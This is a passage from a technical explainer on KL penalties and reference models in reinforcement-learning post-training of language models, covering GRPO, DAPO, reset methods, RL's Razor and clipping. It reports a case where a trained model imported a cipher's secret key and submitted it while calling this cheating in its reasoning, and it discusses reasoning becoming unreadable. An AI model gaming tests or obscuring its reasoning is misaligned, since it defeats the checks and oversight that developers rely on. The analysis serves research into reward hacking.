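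Some methods now combine several anchors. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, extend DPO to groups of ranked responses that the policy generates for mathematics and programming problems. Their loss contains a fixed reference, as DPO's does, but they add a separate KL penalty on each token to keep the policy from moving too far. They also pull the policy towards a verified solution where one exists. This pull is strong at first, when few of the policy's own answers are correct, and weakens as more of them become correct. A verified solution can provide guidance that the reference model cannot, because it does not depend on which answers an earlier model assigned high probability.

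## Training that drops the penalty

Since 2025, many developers have trained reasoning models and agents with beta set to zero, and the resulting models were capable and coherent. The rewards in this training mostly come from checks, such as comparing an answer with the known solution or running a program's unit tests. This weakens premise 2, that the reward is reliable only on responses like those in the reward model's training data. A unit test has no training data and applies the same standard to strange code as to ordinary code.

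### Why a check is harder to over-optimise

Several of these recipes adapt group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one against the rest:

advantage = ( reward − group average ) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a correct response earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and 4 of 16 responses to a prompt are correct. Each correct response then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Once all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero and the prompt stops changing the policy.

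A reward model hardly ever gives two different responses exactly the same score, so the policy can nearly always raise its score by moving further from its starting distribution. GRPO also magnifies small differences in score. If half the group scores 2.01 and the other half 1.99, the advantages are 1 and −1, as large as if half the answers had been right and half wrong. Lambert considers checkable rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models.

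Automatic checks can still be wrong. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces 14,601 command-line tasks for training models, each with an automatic test. A judge model found that 76% of the tests were too weak to enforce a correct solution and that 11% of the tasks gave away the answer, so the team repaired most of them. One of their trained models, asked to break a cipher, imported the secret key instead. The model called this cheating in its reasoning but submitted the solution anyway. It scored zero, though a weaker test might have rewarded it. Importing a key takes only a line or two of ordinary code, so a KL penalty might have done little to discourage it.

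### Recipes with a beta of zero

In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They removed the KL term, arguing that a model learning long reasoning can move far from its starting point and so doesn't need the restriction. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from almost zero to 50%. DeepSeek's comparable model had reached 47% in twice as many training steps.

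When a policy moves far from its starting model, a limit on that distance could get in the way, though this doesn't show that the limit is useless. If the starting model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the closest policy that always solves it is 4.6 nats away. A policy that also adopts a new style of reasoning, at 0.05 nats per token over 10,000 tokens, is 500 nats away. Even a beta of 0.001 would then subtract 0.5 from its reward, a quarter of the gap between a right and a wrong answer. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of removing the penalty. Plain GRPO reached 30%, and the researchers attribute the other 20 points to five changes.

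*UloRL* (2025) followed the same recipe in dropping the penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a large model for coding and agent work, reports that the team removed the penalty from its reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

Ivison and colleagues, who include Lambert, trained with and without a KL penalty. Their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered the reward overall, so they set beta to zero. They give no figures for this comparison. To keep training stable, they computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, generated 32 responses to each prompt and changed how the algorithm limits each update. They also tested a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the best one. This is a form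 of early stopping, which Gao and colleagues had found to be as good for true quality as a penalty.

The nine-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 21% to 33%. An earlier version of the recipe also raised the model's AIME score from 73% to 91%, although the training tasks were not competition mathematics. Training without a penalty therefore doesn't always damage other skills.

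### Recipes that keep a penalty and reset the reference

ProRL keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a newer version of the policy. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites ProRL as evidence that, with these resets, the penalty still prevents overfitting and keeps long runs stable without the loss in performance that led others to drop it.

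In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation. They prove that basic policy-gradient training can make the best response extremely rare before its probability recovers, even if the starting model gives that response at least one time in six. They call this drop coverage collapse. The average reward rises throughout. In the case they construct, any run that ends up nearly optimal goes through the collapse, with or without a penalty.

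Training can make the best answer less likely even as the average reward rises. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 17%, a decent answer earns 0.9 and has 60%, and thousands of answers that earn 0 share the rest. The average reward is 0.71. With a learning rate of 1, a gradient step changes each answer's logit by its probability times its lead over the average reward, which is 0.049 for the best answer and 0.114 for the decent one. Because the decent answer's logit rises more, the best answer falls to 16.5% after one step, while the average reward rises to 0.725. After about 75 steps, the average reward is 0.89, but the best answer is down to about 4%, so the policy rarely produces it and has few chances to learn from it.

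A strong fixed penalty would prevent this but also keep the policy far from the best one. A weak penalty takes effect only after most of the damage is done. Resets allow a strong penalty because each round needs to make only a small improvement. At a beta of 1, the penalised optimum raises the best answer's probability from 17% to 21% in the first round, and each reset lets it rise further. Resets compound any error in the reward, but that matters less when the reward is a reliable check. The guarantees in Huang and colleagues' theory cover simplified policies built on fixed features, so they don't establish how a full language model behaves.

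The same theory treats the training methods of earlier Kimi models as resets in disguise. Those methods use a squared loss to fit

beta × log( policy / previous policy )

to the reward minus a baseline. This is the identity behind DPO, with the previous policy in place of a fixed reference. A recipe can therefore lack a fixed reference model and still hold the policy close to a recent version of itself.

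The penalty that some recipes dropped may also have been unusually weak. Liu and colleagues show that GRPO's standard KL term acts on the policy differently from the ordinary penalty. The table compares how strongly each version lowers the probability of a sampled response, before multiplying by beta. A negative number means the penalty raises the probability.

| Policy probability ÷ reference probability | Ordinary penalty | GRPO's version |
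|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 |

In GRPO's version of the penalty, the gradient weight on responses that have become more likely never exceeds 1, so it is nearly the same whether a response has become ten or a thousand times more likely. The penalty can also push very hard on responses the policy has made rarer, which can destabilise training. Comparing GRPO with and without this term is therefore weak evidence of what a correctly calculated penalty would do.

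### What still goes wrong

Responses can still lose variety when a model is trained on checkable rewards. *DAPO* reports that in early runs with standard algorithms, entropy fell quickly and some groups of responses were nearly identical. It attributes part of this to clipping, which stops an update from raising a token's probability by more than about 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can approach 1. Raising the upper limit to 28% kept the responses more varied.

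They also found gibberish and repeated words in excessively long responses. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens within each response before averaging across responses, so a token in a 10,000-token response has a tenth of the weight of one in a 1,000-token response. As a result, training did little to correct long stretches of nonsense. Giving every token the same weight stopped the unhealthy growth in length and entropy. These repairs changed the loss without restoring the penalty.

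A check on the final answer also doesn't measure how readable the reasoning is. A policy could mix languages or develop a shorthand that people can't follow without losing any reward, as long as its answers stayed correct. A KL penalty would discourage this only weakly. If the reference model would switch language at a given point one time in a thousand, making the switch certain adds 6.9 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.007 at a beta of 0.001. A reward for staying in one language would be far more direct. A limited search found no training report that compares mixed-language or unreadable reasoning with and without a penalty, so how much the penalty helps is unknown. In the cipher example, a model trained at a beta of zero still reasoned clearly enough for people to see that it knew it was cheating.

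Loss of earlier skills has better documentation. The *GLM-5* team trained first on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general conversation, and warns that such a sequence can gradually degrade what the model learned before. The last stage of training therefore uses the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers. It replaces the reward-based advantage of each token with

log( teacher probability / policy probability ).

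Averaged over the policy's own responses, this equals the negative KL divergence from the policy to the teacher. So the team dropped the KL term to learn faster, but later trained almost entirely on one. In that later training, the policy stayed close to models that had already learned the relevant skills, following each model on prompts from that model's own stage.

### RL's Razor

Reinforcement learning may keep a policy fairly close to its starting distribution even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward depended only on success or failure, with no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings for each method and tested the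 language models on six unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning had left the old skills almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning had damaged them, most of all after mathematics training.

The name refers to their explanation that training on the model's own samples tends to find a policy close to the start among those that solve the task. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 20% of the time and by method B 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. The closest policy that always succeeds uses A 80% of the time and B 20%, and is 1.4 nats from the start. Supervised training on another model's solutions, all of which use B, leads to a policy that is no more accurate but is 3 nats from the start.

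Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses and makes the wrong ones less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two features separately. A version that only reinforced the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO. SimPO, which makes wrong answers less likely but trains on existing text, forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. Forgetting therefore depended on the source of the responses.

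They also found that the KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting, with an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit. This often-quoted figure comes from a tiny network that learned to label digits as odd or even while the researchers measured what it forgot about pictures of clothing. In the language model experiments, R² was 0.71. They averaged the divergence over the starting model's responses, whereas the usual penalty averages over the responses of the model being trained. In the small network, the usual direction predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of how much the parameters had changed were less predictive, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58.

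The researchers tested this more directly in the small network, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit. This let them calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's existing predictions. The network forgot less after supervised training on those labels than after reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that closeness itself protects old skills, at least in that network.

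Other results suggest the rule is less exact. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27 for a linear fit). A larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Each estimate used 100 examples, so noise may partly explain the weak correlation.

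Reinforcement learning doesn't always find the solution closest to the starting model, either. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that it does under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. An ordinary gradient step favours whichever correct answer is already more common, so method A, the more common one, would gain on method B. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with ones and twos, the model ended up producing only one of the two numbers in almost every run, although the closest solution would have kept both.

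RL's Razor gives a reason to stay close to the starting model even when the reward is sound, since a policy that moves less also forgets less. Training on a policy's own samples tends to keep it close, which makes an explicit penalty less necessary for limiting forgetting. But this tendency only affects which of the high-scoring policies training reaches, so it offers no protection if the wrong policies score well. Ziegler and colleagues' policy learned from its own samples and still produced cheerful gibberish.

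### Closeness to the model that wrote the samples

The newer recipes still limit how far the policy can move, but they measure from the model that generated the current batch of responses, called the sampler, rather than from the starting model. Reinforcement learning often updates the policy several times on the same batch, and these updates are reliable only while the policy resembles the sampler. PPO and GRPO therefore clip the ratio of the two models' probabilities for each token, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2.

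This limit is measured from the policy that sampled the current batch, so it moves as the policy changes. If a token's probability can grow by 20% with each new batch, it can go from 1% to 90% in 25 batches. The policy can therefore end up far from the reference model even if it stays close to the policy that sampled each batch.

Training agents has made it harder to keep the policy close to the sampler. Developers generate text with one program and train with another, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same model. If they differed by 1% on every token in the same direction, their probabilities for a 1,000-token response would differ by a factor of about 21,000. A long task can also span several updates, so different versions of the policy write different parts of one response. Ivison and colleagues saw instability grow once tasks took more than 10 turns, and saw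 none in pilot runs with fewer than 5. Lambert concludes that drift from the sampler is now the main cause of failure in this kind of training, ahead of drift from the starting model.

In *GLM-5*, training ignores any token whose probability differs between the two programs by more than a factor of two, and discards responses begun by a version of the policy that is too old. A routine for selecting earlier tokens didn't always return the same result, and this small inconsistency caused performance and entropy to drop sharply within a few steps.

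Ivison and colleagues used divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which limits the difference between a token's old and new probabilities instead of their ratio. Their recipe sets the threshold at 0.1. If a token's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, it has tripled, so PPO would clip it, but the difference is only 0.002, which DPPO allows. If a token's probability falls from 95% to 80%, the ratio is 0.84, which PPO allows, but the difference of 0.15 exceeds DPPO's threshold. DPPO therefore gives rare tokens more room to grow and restricts changes that move a lot of probability.

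These methods keep each update accurate, so the policy increases its reward more reliably, whether or not that reward is right. None of them replaces the KL penalty as a safeguard against a faulty reward.

### When the reward is still learned

Most preference training can't check answers for correctness, because no test can decide whether a condolence letter is tactful or an explanation is clear. It does share the other safeguards, which are training on the policy's own samples and limiting each update. Gao and colleagues' unpenalised PPO runs had both, yet true quality still fell as the reward model's score rose. The success of a zero beta on mathematics and code is therefore weak evidence that a zero beta would work with a reward model.

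For general conversation, the *GLM-5* team combines fixed rules, reward models and language models acting as judges, because it considers reward models the most open to exploitation. It also adds responses written by human experts, because it found that training only on model-written text leads to verbose and formulaic answers.

The recipes show that a fixed reference model is one of several limits on how far a model moves from its starting distribution, and that it can slow the learning of new skills. A developer who trains one model on both problems with a sound test and prompts scored by a reward model can set beta to zero for the former and keep it positive for the latter.
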